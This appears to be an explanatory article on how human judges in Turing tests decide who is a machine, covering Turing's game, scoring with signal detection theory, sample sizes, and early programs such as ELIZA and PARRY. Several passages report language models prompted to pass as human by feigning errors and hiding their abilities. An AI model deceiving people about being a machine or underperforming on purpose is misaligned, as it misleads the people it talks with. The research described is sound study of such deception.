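# Human judges in tests of conversational AI: how expectations, time and questions affect who is taken for a machine

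## What are judges asked to do in a human-or-machine test?

In a human-or-machine test, a person exchanges typed messages with one or more hidden partners and then says whether each one is a human or a computer program. The best-known form is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Researchers have since run many versions of it, at first with simple chatbots and in recent years with large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In every version a person makes the judgement, and papers often call this person the interrogator. The word *judge* is more general, since in some tests people only read a finished conversation. The human or machine being judged is the *witness*, a word Turing himself used.

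### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and wanted to replace it with a question about how well a machine could do in a particular game. He first described a version without a machine, played by a man (A), a woman (B) and a judge of either sex. The judge sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must decide which is the man and which is the woman. The judge asks them questions, and they type their replies, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the judge cannot identify them by voice. The man tries to make the judge choose wrongly. When asked about the length of his hair, for instance, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the judge, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman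 and that the judge should not listen to the other player, but this does not help, because the man can write the same.

Then a machine takes the man's part. The judge now has to tell a machine from a human being, and the machine's role, like the man's before, is to make the judge identify them wrongly.

Turing did not say at this point who plays B, and some commentators concluded that the machine has to pass for a woman. In his introduction to the 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, Jack Copeland thinks this unlikely. Later in the paper Turing has a man play B, and in 1952 he spoke of a machine that pretends to be a man. Modern experiments follow this reading, and the machine simply tries to pass for a person.

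The machine may lie or do badly on purpose. In Turing's specimen dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, then takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and gives 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Turing remarked that a man who tried to pass for a machine would be given away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine that plays a human being must instead hide its speed and accuracy.

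Turing asked whether the judge will "decide wrongly as often" when a machine plays as in the game between the man and the woman. On this wording, the machine has to fool judges as often as the men pass for women, but it does not have to fool every judge, or half of them.

### The five-minute forecast

The figures most people associate with the Turing test come from a prediction later in the paper. Turing wrote that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The machine would therefore deceive the judge in at least 30% of games.

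In 2014 the organisers of an event marking the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death used these figures as a pass mark. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33% of the judges, and media around the world reported that a computer had passed the Turing test. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, argue that the event mistook a prediction for a criterion, and many scholars of Turing agree. Turing's wording supports them. He introduced the passage as a statement of his "own beliefs" and ended it with a short defence of conjecture in science. Several pages earlier, he had replaced "Can machines think?" with a question that contains no percentage or time limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges are all adjustable parameters of the test,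 and Turing fixed them only for his prediction.

In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said it would take at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. If 70% after five minutes had been his pass mark, he would, within two years, have moved the date of success from about 2000 to 2052 or later. He may have grown more cautious, but the two statements fit together more easily if the 1950 forecast described an intermediate stage that machines would reach long before they could play the full game well.

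People who treat Turing's forecast as a rule have a practical reason. Experimenters have to decide how long each game lasts and how many to run, and Turing stipulated neither, according to the entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Five minutes and 70% are the only figures of this kind in his paper, and the five minutes in particular have become customary.

### One witness or two

In the radio discussion, Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), Turing replaced the lone judge with a jury and had it face a single hidden witness. He wanted jurors who were not experts on machines. He worried that jurors who feared the embarrassment of being fooled might answer "machine" every time without proper consideration, so each jury was to judge quite a number of times, and the witness would sometimes really be a man. To pass, the machine had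 to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury, but Turing did not say how large a proportion.

The proposals of 1950 and 1952 correspond to the two formats that researchers use today.

In a *two-party test*, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human or machine. The usual score is the *pass rate*, the share of games in which judges call a given kind of witness human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), judges had five minutes with a single witness, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had a pass rate of 54%. The human witnesses had a higher pass rate, though some judges took real people for machines.

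In a *three-party test*, the judge talks to one human and one machine at the same time and says which is the human. The score is the *win rate*, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine. *Judge accuracy* is the share in which the judge picks the human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports five-minute games in which judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 185 times out of 254, a win rate of 73% and a judge accuracy of 27%.

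GPT-4.5 reached this figure with the help of a *persona prompt*, instructions that give a language model a particular human character and way of writing. Jones and Bergen told the model to write as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they also ran games without a persona. In those games, they gave the model some background, such as recent news and a description of the game's interface, but told it little about how to behave beyond that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human.

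The judge's task depends on the format of the test. In a two-party test, the judge has one witness and can compare it only with a mental picture of how people write. The judge may also not know how many of the witnesses are machines (the *base rate*), and a judge who leans towards one answer (*response bias*) can give it in every game. In a three-party test, the judge has two witnesses and can compare the machine with a real person. As Jones explains in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the judges know that one witness is a human and the other an AI, so even someone who suspects machines everywhere must pick one of the two as the human.

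For these reasons Jones and Bergen expected the three-party test to be harder for a machine. One drawback is that the judge has to divide the time between two conversations, so a five-minute game leaves about half that time for each witness. Another is that the result depends on the human witness as well as the machine. If that person is curt, evasive or bored, the machine may win without doing anything remarkable.

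### Three pass marks

Both formats produce a percentage, and researchers and competition organisers have used three different thresholds for it.

The lowest pass mark, which comes from Turing's forecast, requires a machine to deceive judges in at least 30% of games. A machine can therefore pass even when judges identify it correctly in 70% of games, which is much better than guessing.

A stricter pass mark is 50%. In a three-party test, a judge who guessed at random would pick the machine half the time, so a 50% win rate means that the judges as a group did no better than guessing. Jones and Bergen used this mark, as did the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition that ran from 1991 to 2019 and offered a silver medal for fooling half the judges in a three-party test. No program ever won that medal. In a two-party test, 50% is harder to interpret because it has to be compared with the pass rate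 of the human witnesses.

Whether a model passes can depend on which of the two marks is used. Without a persona prompt, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B had win rates of 36% and 38% in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. On these combined figures, both models passed by the rule applied to Eugene Goostman but fell short of the chance standard.

The remaining mark is parity with the man-imitates-woman game. The experimenter runs both of Turing's games and checks whether the machine deceives judges as often as the men do. This takes a good deal of extra work, and hardly anyone has done it. Temtsin and colleagues did so at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with 37 games of each type and no time limit. Judges correctly identified the man and the woman in 16 games, or 43%. When the pair was a human and GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model from 2023, they were right in 36 games, or 97%.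 The men therefore deceived their judges 21 times, and the machine did so once. The model is now old, so the experiment is still useful mainly for the men's result, which gives a figure for the parity mark.

That value was close to chance, but the uncertainty is large because there were so few games (the 95% interval for judge accuracy runs from 28% to 59%). Temtsin and colleagues accept that they have no statistical reason to prefer one mark over another, and recommend parity because it is closer to what Turing wrote. The two marks could differ in another group. If judges there caught the male impostors 80% of the time, a machine that fooled only 20% of judges would reach parity but fail even the 30% mark.

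Scholars disagree about whether Turing meant the first game as a standard for comparison. His biographer, Andrew Hodges, called it a red herring. Copeland replies that it is part of the scoring protocol, and he seems to be right about the 1950 paper, since the question Turing offered as a replacement for "Can machines think?" includes the comparison. It is less clear that Turing kept this standard, because in the version with the jury he spoke instead of fooling a considerable proportion of jurors.

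### Identifying a machine and rating its answers

In all these tests, the experimenter can tell whether the judge's verdict is right, because the experimenter knows whether each label stood for a person or a machine. People also judge AI systems by reading two answers to the same request and saying which is better, or by giving a single answer a mark on a scale. Developers use such ratings to compare models and to train new ones.

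A rater who compares answers usually knows that a machine wrote them, so there is no identity to guess. Often there is also no answer key, so a vote for a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy correct one goes unnoticed until somebody checks the facts. In a human-or-machine test, the experimenter can tell that a judge took a machine for a person by looking up the label. The two tasks also reward different behaviour. A machine that adds two five-digit numbers instantly and correctly will please a rater but may give itself away in Turing's game.

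### What the judge brings to the verdict

Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of human behaviour at least as much as of machines. Much of this behaviour depends on what judges already expect about what a program can do, how an ordinary person writes and how likely they are to meet a machine. The witness's supposed identity can change these expectations. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that judges may have forgiven Eugene Goostman's gaps in conversation because they believed they were talking to a 13-year-old boy.

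Judges also need time, and tests differ greatly in how much they allow. Players of the online game *Human or Not?* had two minutes. Loebner Prize judges had between 5 and 25 minutes, depending on the year. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the median conversation was only eight messages long, which leaves little room to follow up a suspicion. When Temtsin and colleagues let judges play for as long as they liked, games with a machine averaged about 14 minutes, and games with a man and a woman about 24.

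Turing said on the radio that the judge may ask anything, and that the questions need not really be questions, any more than those in a law court are. Two judges with the same five minutes can therefore question a witness very differently, one making small talk and the other setting a series of traps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, success in many long games against skilled players would be much stronger evidence of intelligence than success in one short game against novices. Turing preferred jurors who were not experts on machines, which is a little at odds with this view. Most experiments have followed his preference, using students and paid online volunteers as judges.

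## How should verdicts be scored, and what does "no better than chance" show?

GPT-4's pass rate of 54% looks like a success when compared with chance, or 50%, but just short of success when compared with the 67% pass rate of real people in the same experiment. Researchers make both comparisons, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine.

### The 2024 two-party study

Jones and colleagues recruited 500 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group served as human witnesses, who tried to convince the judges that they were human. Each judge in the other four groups had one conversation, with a human, GPT-4, the older model GPT-3.5, or ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. After exclusions, there were 101 conversations each with humans and GPT-3.5, and 100 each with GPT-4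 and ELIZA.

The judge wrote first, and no message could exceed 300 characters. An instant reply would have revealed a machine, so the software delayed the language models' messages, with longer delays for longer messages. Both GPT models were given a prompt describing a young, terse and slightly cheeky person who makes typing errors and is bad at maths. The researchers had tried many prompts in an earlier exploratory study and kept the most successful one. After five minutes, or sooner if they wished, the judges answered "human" or "AI", rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and explained their choice.

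Judges called the human witnesses human in 67% of games, GPT-4 in 54%, GPT-3.5 in 50% and ELIZA in 22%.

The published version (June 2025) adds a replication with undergraduates. Jones and colleagues report that the later OpenAI model GPT-4o, given the same prompt, had a pass rate of 77%, compared with 71% for the human witnesses. According to *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025), the 111 students played 616 games for course credit, 395 of them against machines, and took turns at random as judge and witness. The machines were ELIZA and several versions of GPT-4o with different prompts, so the 77% applies to one prompt and not to the model in general.

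### At chance, but below the human rate

If GPT-4's true pass rate were 50%, 54 passes out of 100 would be an ordinary result. Jones and colleagues estimate that the true rate lies between 44% and 63%. The human witnesses passed 68 times out of 101, too often to put down to luck if their true rate were 50%. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, therefore describes GPT-4's result as statistically indistinguishable from chance but still short of the human threshold.

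The evidence for a gap between GPT-4 and the humans is a little weaker than the 2024 paper suggests. The paper reports a significant difference, with a p-value of 0.017 (the probability of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal). But the counts, 68 out of 101 for the humans and 54 out of 100 for GPT-4, give a p-value of about 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Comparing the humans with GPT-3.5 would give the printed value, so the analysis probably used the wrong model as its reference. The best estimate of the gap is still 13 points, but with about 100 games on each side, the data narrowly fail to rule out a gap of zero.

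Even a secure 50% would not show that the judges were guessing, because that also depends on how often they recognised the human witnesses. Suppose they called GPT-4 human 54% of the time. If they had recognised 90% of the humans, GPT-4 would have been fairly easy to detect. If they had recognised only 54%, they would have shown no ability to tell the two apart.

Overall accuracy, the share of all games in which judges were right, has a different weakness. In the 2024 study it was about 60%, but three quarters of the witnesses were machines, so a judge who always answered "machine" would have scored 75%. In the replication, 64% of the games were against machines, and the students' accuracy was also 64%, the same score they would have got by always answering "machine". *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), an earlier study by the same group, points out that raw accuracy mixes up two abilities,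 recognising machines and recognising humans, and recommends a measure that takes both into account.

### Sensitivity and response bias

That measure comes from *signal detection theory*, which separates how well a judge can tell two things apart from how readily the judge gives one answer. The theory assumes that every conversation gives the judge an impression, which can be placed on a scale, of how human the witness seemed. The impressions made by human witnesses form a bell curve on this scale, and so do those made by machines, usually a little lower down. The judge has a cut-off on the scale and answers "human" whenever the impression lies above it.

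*Sensitivity*, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The unit is the standard deviation of the curves, which the simplest version of the theory takes to be equal. If H is the human pass rate and F the machine's pass rate, then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 0.44 for 67% and about 0.10 for 54%, so d' for GPT-4 is 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34. For ELIZA, z(22%) is about −0.77, so d' is 0.44 − (−0.77) = 1.21. Many papers count "machine" as the positive answer instead, which leaves d' unchanged.

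*Response bias*, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point midway between the two curves:

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

With this sign convention, a negative value means that judges lean towards "human" and a positive value that they lean towards "machine".

| Machine witness | Human pass rate | Machine pass rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA (2024) | 67% | 22% | 1.21 | 0.17 |
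| GPT-3.5 (2024) | 67% | 50% | 0.44 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4 (2024) | 67% | 54% | 0.34 | −0.27 |
| GPT-4o (replication) | 71% | 77% | −0.19 | −0.65 |

The values of c for the three machines of 2024 differ even though the judges came from the same pool and did not know which kind of witness they would get. The judges' cut-off stayed the same, but the midpoint is lower on the scale when the machine is as unconvincing as ELIZA. A value of c therefore describes a group of judges facing a particular machine, not a fixed trait of the judges.

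Judges who answer "human" to everybody show why d' is needed. They give every machine a pass rate of 100%, so even ELIZA would pass a two-party test that used only the machine's score. They also give human witnesses 100%, so H and F are equal and d' is zero. Strictly, z is infinite at 100%, so researchers apply a small correction. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* adds half a game to each count and one game to each total before calculating the rates.

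Bias can matter even when judges are less extreme. Rathi and colleagues gave transcripts of the student games to other students and to GPT-4o, and asked both whether each witness was a human or an AI. The students were right 60% of the time and GPT-4o 49% of the time, and the researchers concluded that GPT-4o is less sensitive to the difference than people are. But GPT-4o answered "human" for 81% of the transcripts. It was right about 92% of the human witnesses and 25% of the machines, which gives a d' of about 0.73. The students' rates, 73% and 53%, give about 0.69. By this measure GPT-4o separated humans from machines as well as the students did, and it was less accurate because it answered "human" so often when most of the witnesses were machines. These values are rough because they pool very different machines, but GPT-4o's d' was also higher for ELIZA alone (about 2.4, compared with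 about 1.8 for the students).

In theory, a change in what judges expect should move c and leave d' unchanged. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this prediction to check whether signal detection theory fits language models that act as judges. The experimenters added a sentence to the prompt saying that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI. This sentence gives the judge a reason to answer "AI" more or less often, but doesn't help it tell AI texts from the others.

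The measure also depends on which answers it includes. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), people judged whether their teammates were human or AI, and could answer "not sure". The researchers left those answers out of d'. If people tend to be unsure about the hardest cases, d' will be higher than it would be if everyone had to choose.

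Each judge in the 2024 study played only once, so the d' of 0.34 describes the whole group. It may be a little too low for the typical judge, because pooling verdicts lowers the measured d' if some judges have a stricter cut-off than others. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval for GPT-4's d' of about 0 to 0.7 given the number of games.

### A choice between two witnesses

The three-party test largely removes response bias, because the cut-off plays no part when the judge has to pick one of two witnesses.

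Signal detection theory can predict how often such a judge will be right. The judge gets one impression from the human and one from the machine, and picks the witness with the higher value. On average the human's value is higher by d'. The difference between two independent impressions varies more than either of them does alone, with a standard deviation of √2 instead of 1. The judge is right whenever the difference is above zero, so

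expected judge accuracy = Φ(d' / √2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. For GPT-4, 0.34 divided by 1.41 is 0.24, and Φ(0.24) is about 60%. The same group of judges, faced with GPT-4 and a person side by side, should pick the person in about six games out of ten. A machine that was "at chance" in the two-party test would then have a win rate of about 40%.

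For ELIZA, the formula predicts 80% judge accuracy and a 20% win rate. In Jones and Bergen's later three-party games, ELIZA's win rate was 23%, according to UC San Diego. This agreement is encouraging but only a loose check, because the judges were different people and had to split five minutes between two witnesses.

The formula also works in reverse, so results from different formats can be compared. *Represented but misread* uses how strongly a model leans towards "AI" on each text to calculate how often an AI text scores higher than a human one. This figure, called the area under the curve, is the accuracy the model would have if it had to choose between one text of each kind. Multiplying its z-value by √2 gives d', even if the model's cut-off is unknown.

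Judges making a forced choice may still have another bias, a preference for the witness on the left or the answer that comes first. Random placement stops this preference from favouring the machine, but the preference still pulls accuracy towards 50%, since a judge who always picks the left-hand witness is right half the time.

### When the machine wins too often

Guessing does not produce a win rate well above 50%. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games in Jones and Bergen's study, so judge accuracy was 27%, and multiplying z(27%) by √2 gives a d' of about −0.87. The size of d' shows that the judges noticed a difference between the two witnesses, and the minus sign shows that they mislabelled them. Someone who simply reversed every verdict would have identified the machine in 73% of games, which would have been impossible if GPT-4.5 and the human witnesses had been indistinguishable.

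*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), a study of written answers, found a reversal of this kind among machine judges. When GPT-4 had to pick the human answer from a pair, its d' was −1.11, because it chose the longer answer and the machine's answers tended to be longer.

The student replication has a less negative value, −0.19, from pass rates of 77% and 71%. That six-point gap could easily be luck. However, Rathi and colleagues report that the students who read the transcripts called the same version of GPT-4o human 84% of the time and the real people 73% of the time, a difference too large for chance to explain well. These readers saw the same conversations as the original judges, so the two results are not independent.

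*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that, by the logic of the test, a machine should never outperform humans, so its best possible score is 50%. This is right if the aim is a machine that behaves as people do. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) gives a historical reason to think this was Turing's aim. It argues that he wanted to model an ordinary mind rather than an exceptional one, and quotes his wartime remark that all he was after was "just a *mediocre* brain". On this reading, a machine that strikes judges as more human than people do has gone beyond Turing's aim and so failed to meet it.

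The AI researchers Hayes and Ford anticipated this in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), long before any machine could do it. They pointed out that in a contest with one human and one machine, the machine has to persuade the judge that the human is the machine. It therefore has to watch the impression it makes and hide any inhuman talents, and the result, they wrote, would be "an artificial con artist". A persona prompt that tells a model to misspell words and be bad at maths is an instruction to hide such talents.

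For someone worried about fraud, a win rate of 73% is worse than 50%, so it makes sense to count both as passes. The same holds if the standard is parity with Turing's man-imitates-woman game. But a 73% win rate supports the claim that judges *preferred* the machine as the human, and is evidence against the claim that they could not tell the two apart.

### Can an experiment show that there is no difference?

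Hayes and Ford raised a more basic objection. They wrote that one of the first things a graduate student in psychology learns is never to design an experiment to detect nothing. When experimenters find no difference, there may be none, or they may not have looked hard enough, and they can't say in advance how hard they need to look. The imitation game is an experiment of this kind, since the machine passes when the judge fails to find a difference. Hayes and Ford added that the outcome depends on how clever and knowledgeable the judge is, which the rules don't specify.

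Jones and colleagues agree that a result near 50% could come from judges who guess at random or from an experiment that is too small. To address this, they included ELIZA as a *manipulation check*, a deliberately weak witness that judges ought to catch. They decided before collecting the data that GPT-4 would pass only if its pass rate did not differ significantly from 50% and ELIZA's was significantly below 50%. ELIZA's pass rate was 22%, with an interval of 15% to 31%, so the judges were paying attention and the method could detect a machine. GPT-4 passed under this rule.

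The check rules out the worst explanation, that the judges answered at random. It does less to show that the experiment was large enough to detect a small effect, because ELIZA was easy to spot, with a pass rate 28 points below chance. With 100 games, an experiment has at least an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 50% only if the departure is about 14 points or more. If judges could spot GPT-4 in 55% or 58% of games, that ability would probably have gone undetected, however reliably they caught ELIZA.

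Jones and colleagues also cite the judges' confidence, which averaged 73% when they called GPT-4 human, as a sign that they were not guessing. Confidence shows that the judges thought they had a reason, but the reason may have been a bad one. In games with human witnesses, more confident judges were less likely to be right.

The fall in d' from 1.21 for ELIZA to 0.34 for GPT-4 measures progress, whether or not either machine passes. This counts against Hayes and Ford's further objection that the imitation game can test only for complete success, and so cannot measure progress towards it.

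### How many games are enough?

The uncertainty in a win rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of games. If 36 games in a three-party test split evenly, 18 to 18, the 95% interval for the true win rate runs from about 34% to 66%. This result is consistent with judges being unable to detect the machine, but also with their detecting it two times out of three. An even split over 100 games narrows the interval to between 40% and 60%.

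A rule that lets a machine pass if its score is "not significantly below 50%" is therefore easier to pass in a small experiment. A machine that won 13 out of 36 games, or 36%, would pass, because coin flips give results like this fairly often. The same 36% over 250 games would clearly fail. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* attributes a rule of this kind to Jones and Bergen, whose experiments were large enough that GPT-4.5 without a persona failed it.

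An *equivalence test* avoids this problem because it requires evidence for the claim that there is no difference. The experimenter first chooses a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter, say five points on either side of 50%. The data must then rule out a true rate of 45% or lower and a true rate of 55% or higher. With too few games, the machine fails to show equivalence, whereas under the other rule it would have passed.

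For a machine whose true win rate is exactly 50%, the number of games needed is approximately

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 860

The 1.645 comes from testing each possibility at the 5% level, and the 1.282 from wanting an 80% chance of success. The 0.25 is the variance of a single game with even odds, and 0.05 is the margin. Even with 860 games, the observed win rate must fall between about 48% and 52% for the test to succeed. A margin of ten points would need only about 215 games, but judges who are right 59% of the time would then count as unable to tell the difference.

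A margin of five points allows a sensitivity (d') of up to about 0.18 in either direction. The estimate for GPT-4 in 2024 was nearly twice that, so the study did not show that GPT-4 was equivalent to a person within this margin, and it was far too small to have done so.

A two-party test needs many more games because both pass rates are uncertain. An experimenter would need roughly 1,500 games with machines and another 1,500 with people to show, with the same error rates, that a machine's pass rate is within five points of a human pass rate of about 67%. This is a strong practical reason to use the three-party format, even though each of its games needs an extra person as witness.

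These figures assume that every game comes from a different judge, as in the 2024 study. The 616 games in the replication came from 111 students. A student who was gullible in one game was probably gullible in the next, so the games carry less information than 616 games with separate judges. *Represented but misread* has a similar problem with texts that came from the same source, and calculates its intervals by resampling whole groups of related texts instead of single texts.

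The margin is a matter of choice. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) includes one in its definitions, under which one agent can imitate another to within a tolerance ε (epsilon). Its strictest definition uses no judge and compares the full range of replies the two agents might give in any context. If ε were 0.2, even a perfect judge who saw a single reply, equally likely to come from either agent, could be right at most 55% of the time. This definition would answer Hayes and Ford's question about what would happen if somebody looked harder, because no one could beat that limit by looking harder at the reply. But according to the paper, there is no good way to test it, since the number of possible contexts is infinite. Any real experiment has to use particular judges, and more games with the same kind of judge will not show what a better one would have noticed.

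## Why have people taken simple programs for people?

Some of the programs that judges have taken for people were so simple that their designers could print every rule in a few pages. These programs clearly did not understand the conversation, so the role the program played, the rules of the test or the judge must explain the verdict "human".

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Users typed to it on a typewriter connected to a distant computer and received its replies on the same typewriter. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) wrote that once someone explains such a program plainly, "its magic crumbles away", and he explained ELIZA in detail because he wanted readers to stop being impressed by it.

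ELIZA searches each sentence the user types for keywords. The largest keyword dictionary Weizenbaum had tried contained only about 50. Each keyword has a few sentence patterns, and each pattern has a few ready-made replies with gaps. The program swaps the pronouns in the user's sentence, finds a pattern that fits, and copies part of the sentence into the gap. The keywords and replies make up a script, which is separate from the program. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects patients' statements back to them.

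If a user of DOCTOR types "My sister never listens to me", the program finds the keyword "my". It changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", then finds a pattern for "your" followed by a word for a relative. One of the replies stored with this pattern begins "Who else in your family" and ends with the user's remaining words, so the user may read "Who else in your family never listens to you".

If the user goes on to type "I think everybody ignores me", the program finds two keywords, "I" and "everybody". The script ranks "everybody" higher because Weizenbaum had noticed that people who talk about everybody usually have someone specific in mind. The program may then reply "Can you think of anyone in particular". If the user next types "It rained all week", which contains no keyword, the program prints a stock remark such as "Please go on" or reuses a phrase it stored earlier, as in "Earlier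 you said your sister never listens to you". The user may well believe the therapist has been thinking about the earlier remark, but the program has no information about sisters or rain.

Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one side can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that it is the speaker who makes this assumption and who credits the other side with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability.

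Weizenbaum reported that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He did not say in the paper how many there were, what they had been told or what it took to persuade them. He knew this was weak evidence, since he called it a striking form of Turing's test and then asked what experimental design would make it more rigorous. He also noted that ELIZA worked best when users were first told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist, which makes them less likely to ask for facts.

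The tendency to credit a simple program with understanding or feeling came to be called the *ELIZA effect*. It covers more than mistaking a program for a person. Some users demanded privacy to confide in ELIZA, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, and a person can want privacy without believing that anyone is at the other end. In a 1976 book, Weizenbaum wrote that very short exposure to the program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularised the term "ELIZA effect", gave a milder account. She found that some users tried hard to expose ELIZA as a machine, but that many more understood what it was and avoided questions they knew would confuse it, to keep up the illusion.

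### PARRY and the psychiatrists

In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford built PARRY, a program that played a paranoid patient. It classified each message from the interviewer as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. For example, "You belong in a hospital" counted as malevolent and "I believe what you say is true" as benevolent. This classification raised or lowered three numbers for fear, anger and mistrust. The program used these numbers and the topic to choose a reply from lists of ready-made sentences. If it recognised nothing in a message, it asked what the interviewer meant, continued with the current topic or introduced a new one. A strongly paranoid version expressed delusions about the Mafia, while a weaker version expressed only suspicion.

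In *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (1971), Colby, Hilf and colleagues had eight psychiatrists each interview a real paranoid patient and the program PARRY by teletype. The psychiatrists knew that a computer relayed the messages, and some suspected that it did more, but nobody told them that one of the patients might be a program. They rated how paranoid each reply was from 0 to 9 and explained their ratings aloud. A member of the research team corrected the psychiatrists' spelling mistakes before passing their messages to the program.

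The recorded comments show a judge supplying meaning that PARRY's replies lacked. After PARRY had brought up the underworld, one psychiatrist asked what it meant by that, and the program replied "Shouldn't I be?" The psychiatrist remarked that the question had not worked very well. When the program answered another question with a question, the psychiatrist saw evasiveness, "pretty characteristic" of paranoia. The psychiatrist noticed that a later reply was a plain non sequitur, but suggested that the patient might have become too defensive about the underworld to answer directly. By then the psychiatrist had given the patient the highest possible rating for paranoia.

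During PARRY's development, three clinicians who talked to early versions diagnosed brain damage. Colby and colleagues traced this to the program's poor grasp of language, which made its replies tangential or irrelevant. Even when the replies did not suggest paranoia, these clinicians attributed them to a different illness.

Another 33 psychiatrists rated transcripts of the interviews. Of all 41 judges, 15 rated the program more paranoid than the patient, 20 rated the patient more paranoid, and 6 gave them the same score. This nearly even split, which Colby and colleagues took as evidence of a good simulation, combines two lopsided results. Judges of the strong version rated the program more paranoid by 11 to 2, and judges of the weak version rated the patient more paranoid by 18 to 4. The program passed for a paranoid patient, but neither version matched the real patients closely.

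The test that people usually remember came a year later. For *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, Colby and Hilf (1972) sent pairs of transcripts to 100 randomly chosen American psychiatrists, told them that one transcript in each pair came from a computer program, and asked which one. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 wrong. To address the possible objection that psychiatrists know little about computers, they sent the same pairs to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right and 35 wrong.

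Both results are at chance, but the samples are small, so the 95% intervals are wide, from about 36% to 66% for the psychiatrists and 36% to 60% for the computer scientists. All these judges also read transcripts from the same eight interviewers, so a few lucky conversations could have affected many verdicts.

The larger weakness is that no judge both knew about the program and was able to question it. The interviewers could ask anything, but they thought they were talking to patients. Colby and Hilf deliberately didn't tell them about the program, to avoid questions designed to catch it, which they considered irrelevant. The judges who knew about the program could only read interviews that others had conducted. In one of the published interviews, the doctor asks what brought the patient to the hospital, what upsets him and whether he likes it there. A program can answer all of these questions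 with ready-made sentences. Colby and Hilf admitted that their program would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews.

*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) reprints a 1974 parody in which an unimpressed Weizenbaum announced a model of infantile autism. It responded exactly as he said an autistic patient does, "that is, not at all", and could run on an ordinary typewriter with no computer attached. His description of autism is crude, but his logic is sound. If judges expect the witness to be unresponsive, they cannot identify a program by its lack of response, so their performing at chance is little evidence of how good the program is.

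### The first Loebner contest

On 8 November 1991, ten judges at the Computer Museum in Boston exchanged typed messages with hidden witnesses in the first Loebner Prize contest. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, one of the referees, thought the event had no clear purpose, and his paper criticises the contest as well as reporting on it. The organisers wanted judges and human witnesses with no special expertise in computer science, so they recruited them through a newspaper job advertisement that asked for little more than typing ability.

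The prize committee knew that no program of the time could pass as human in an open conversation, so it limited what the judges could do. Each witness had one topic, and the judge had to stick to it. The rules also banned "trickery or guile" and required judges to respond as they would in a conversation with another person. The referees tried to make this precise by asking whether a judge might say the same thing to a stranger on an aeroplane. If the topic was Washington, it would be natural to ask whether the city had any zoos, but not whether it was bigger than a breadbasket.

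Six programs took part. The committee had planned for four human witnesses, but the rented computers failed and only two could take part. To make up for lost time, the committee cut each conversation from about 15 minutes to about seven. Each judge ranked the eight witnesses from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. On average, the judges ranked both humans above all the programs.

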